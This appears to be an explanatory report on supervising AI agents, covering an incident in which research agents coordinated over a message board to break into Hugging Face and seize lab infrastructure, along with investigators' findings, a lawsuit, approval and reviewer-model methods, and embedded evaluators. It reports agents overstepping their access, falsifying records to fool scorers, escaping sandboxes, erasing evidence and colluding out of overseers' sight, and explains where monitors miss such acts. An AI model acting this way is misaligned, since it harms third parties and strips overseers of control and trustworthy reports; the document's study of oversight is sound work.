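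None of the agents alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. They decided that reporting wasn't part of their task or saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI had put them in an isolated sandbox with no person to ask.

### How OpenAI found out

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know which. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. It had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

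Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. By then, agents in later runs had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The two companies connected their cases on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored with an outside company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI's alert had shown no link to Hugging Face, so the outside record was essential. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

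### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of them. All the cases they found were small tests, easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents nearly always wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer and hardly ever about deceiving people.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues also can't rule out subtler changes they didn't notice.

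OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the notes in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the effects of training. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

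Wijk and colleagues at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied a much larger set. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent trace 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. Because restarts had erased parts of many transcripts, they estimate that they had only a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had also communicated outside the board.

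The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a check against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator control of the store, so the agents could have edited the board before it was copied, though the investigators think this is unlikely.

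Most of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, and many had millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive.

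Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but doubt that they would have noticed a lie. The main sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own technical records of it. Findings about the motives of the agents in the incident are less certain because they depend mostly on a model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

### Is communication itself the problem?

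OpenAI argues that communication between agents can create risks but is not a problem in itself. Its models learn to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes that they generalised from this to unapproved channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that another agent should not have had, rose sharply. It blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

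Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities supports OpenAI's main point, because the agents used their forum for the work Anthropic had given them. But OpenAI's explanation also points to a risk in training agents to work together, which Ho and Denain expected companies to do. Agents that have learned to look for partners may find partners even when developers want the agents isolated, and telling the agents to work alone may not stop them.

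OpenAI's planned changes mostly deal with isolation and monitoring. It is cutting network access for research agents, putting risky ones in stronger sandboxes and restricting or replacing shared services. Models will monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. It expects staff to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one trigger for escalation. Under such a rule, the staff who saw the message board on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI also plans to train models to resist messages from unverified sources.

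OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not test it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he is right, it matters little whether communication between agents is harmful in itself. OpenAI's own account of 27 June strongly supports the claim about warning signs, and the company concedes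 that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Bonta wants the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

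*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the suit's allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents from the state. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Wijk and colleagues examined only one incident, so their work cannot confirm or refute the figure of 80.

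## Can people supervise many agents at once?

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour that could do real damage if wrong. A person who spends 30 seconds checking each of those 2,000 actions would need nearly 17 hours for every hour the agents work. The company would need about 17 reviewers working without breaks to keep up.

Companies supervise many agents in four main ways. Some have a person approve every action, while others require approval only for risky ones. Some have a second model review the actions and alert a person when something looks wrong. Others let the agents work without interruption and check the finished work. Many products combine these methods.

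### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though the command would never run.

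The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the company with 100 agents, each reviewer would reach the 50th request in 25 minutes.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer responsible for a live database would probably pay more attention. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the early and late requests were made under the same test conditions.

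Many users also set up their agents to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of the plan rejections probably concern design rather than safety. Still, reviewing a plan is a better use of a person's time than reviewing a long series of commands, because a plan covers many actions at once and users can usually tell whether it is what they wanted.

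### Asking only about risky actions

People would have much less to check if they had to approve only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's earlier sample, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, the 100 agents would produce 16 irreversible actions an hour, which one person could check in eight minutes. The real number would be higher, because the 2,000 actions in the example include only consequential ones, but it would still be manageable.

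Deciding which actions are risky is difficult. A fixed list works for the easy cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, since the user can review and reverse those edits with git. Shell commands, web requests, outside services and the launch of new workers need closer review. But a fixed list can't separate a harmless shell command from a disastrous one. PocketOS lost its live database when its agent made a deletion that it had guessed would affect only the test system.

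### Letting a model review the actions

Claude Code therefore gives these harder cases to a second model, in auto mode. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favors blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if that first decision is to block.

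When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run instead.

Teams of agents need an extra check. A worker receives its instructions from the lead agent, but a reviewer that monitors only the worker can't tell them apart from the user's own. If the lead agent exceeds its orders, the reviewer could therefore mistake the unauthorised work for an authorised task. Claude Code reviews each assignment when the lead agent hands it out, while it is still clear that the user didn't write it. It also reviews the worker's full history before the results go back, in case the worker has been hijacked by something it read.

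An early version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

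At these rates, the automatic reviewer would needlessly block about eight of the 100 agents' actions an hour, which a person could check in four minutes. If 20 of the 2,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would let three or four through every hour, while people who caught 13.6% would let through about 17.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

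### Rules that nobody stated

An independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 372 cases each. Some tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services or deleting old files and branches, and for each of these the researchers had a list of what the agent was allowed to change. The products' automatic reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the list and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. There was no good evidence that the reviewers could tell the two groups apart.

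The gap between this and Anthropic's 89% is largely because Anthropic's testers and auto mode reviewed clearly dangerous commands, while most of the forbidden actions in the independent test looked ordinary. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved. The benchmark allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request hadn't mentioned this limit.

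Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added one statement to each request, giving the permitted environment, owner and component, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
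| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's reviewer missed 1 in 24 forbidden actions with Claude Opus 5.5, down from 10 in 24, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With Opus 5.5, the reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

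The clearest gain was in what the agents proposed. When all three products repeated the 128 operations tasks with the rules included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The rules came from the answer key, so real users would probably leave some out. Even so, a sentence about whose files an agent may delete takes seconds to write and can prevent many requests that someone would otherwise have to review.

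The test also shows how much the workload depends on the rate of false alarms. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 37% of permitted actions in the original runs. At that rate, if a person checked every block, supervising the 100 agents would take about six people instead of a few minutes of one person's time.

### Checking finished work

Some teams let agents work uninterrupted, then review only the result. According to Anthropic, engineers at Adobe receive finished pull requests from agents that build and check web pages, and research agents at the robotics company Nuro work overnight and leave pull requests for the morning. Reviewing finished work suits people better than handling a stream of small requests, because they can judge the whole change and choose when to review it.

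However, agents can write code faster than people can review it. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 500 lines an hour. Reviewing a program as long as the original Bun, at 535,496 lines, would take more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The agents ported it in 11 days, so Sumner had to rely mainly on the compiler, the tests and other agents to check the port. Automatic approval adds to the amount of code to review. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopt it may differ in other ways.

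Anthropic's experiment measured how people approve commands, so a company can't use its 13.6% figure to predict how many faults its engineers will catch in finished code. They will have faults to catch, since Cognition's reviewing agent regularly finds bugs in Devin's finished work. A company can make reviewing easier by having agents link every claim to its evidence, as Amazon's Kiro team does, so that reviewers don't have to repeat the investigation.

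Reviewing the result is also too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as an email that the agent sent overnight.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, often as agents with access to valuable systems. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

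METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

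The progress report gives no figure for how much of the agents' activity went unreviewed, but a small rogue deployment would be possible only if the companies' review had gaps. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now's commentary on the findings, says the agents work autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure for the next models.

METR also collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. Some broke out of sandboxes or got around safeguards, and some lied to users or erased evidence. Secure AI Now reports that agents also cheated in 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to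 gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. METR expects monitoring to keep working for now because the most advanced models still need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and a monitor can read it. But a monitor can only raise alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the run continue.

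### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company's internal reviewers work for the company, so some researchers want outside evaluators to work inside it too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, can't catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all agents, and testing a model can't reveal those.

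In September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

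OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data; METR may say publicly whether it finds them justified |
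| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

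Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on what it can publish matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, and under these terms Transluce could study such a model but not tell the public what it found.

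Critics think OpenAI has broken a promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

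*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it mostly protects the company when the finding is about its own conduct.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

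Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the objection. METR has also shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In November, it reported that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development, which NPR says raised concern across the field. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can tell the public about a danger but can't order Anthropic to stop an agent. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a government.

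### Investigating what went wrong

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate such incidents. Its post covers the questions an investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. Under the proposal, companies would track incidents systematically, and outsiders would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

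Public reports can't replace this access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that existing reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. Wijk and colleagues had such records for the July attack but lacked the access to training that might have explained the model's behaviour.

The proposal is voluntary, and outsiders can investigate only the incidents they hear about. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described further cases and OpenAI's new process for reporting safety problems internally.

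### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

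The delay to the Act's logging duties also covers Article 14, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents per person and no minimum share of errors that a person must catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people generally have to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. A company whose agent screens job applicants could appoint a trained reviewer with a stop button, give that person 120 decisions an hour to review and argue that it had met its oversight duty. Regulators and courts would decide whether such oversight counts as effective.

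### Does human approval give false assurance?

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the human in the loop an illusion. If a reviewer approves every action but catches only one dangerous command in 20, the log mostly records button clicks, yet it may look like evidence of control. Managers may then give agents broader permissions than they would give unsupervised ones, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a reviewer who had 30 seconds to decide.

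Adding such a reviewer to an automatic one hardly helps. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. One reason is that people have information the model lacks. The user who asked for the old files to be deleted knew whose files they were, while the automatic reviewer could only guess. People also have to settle conflicts between users, such as the one that led to the three agents' contradictory orders.

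The evidence of false assurance comes from people approving long series of small requests. It is a strong reason not to use people that way, but not a reason to stop asking them to set an agent's limits, approve a plan or decide on a large payment, where decisions are few and the person has relevant knowledge. A company that isn't sure whether its reviewers are paying attention can copy Anthropic's test by occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.
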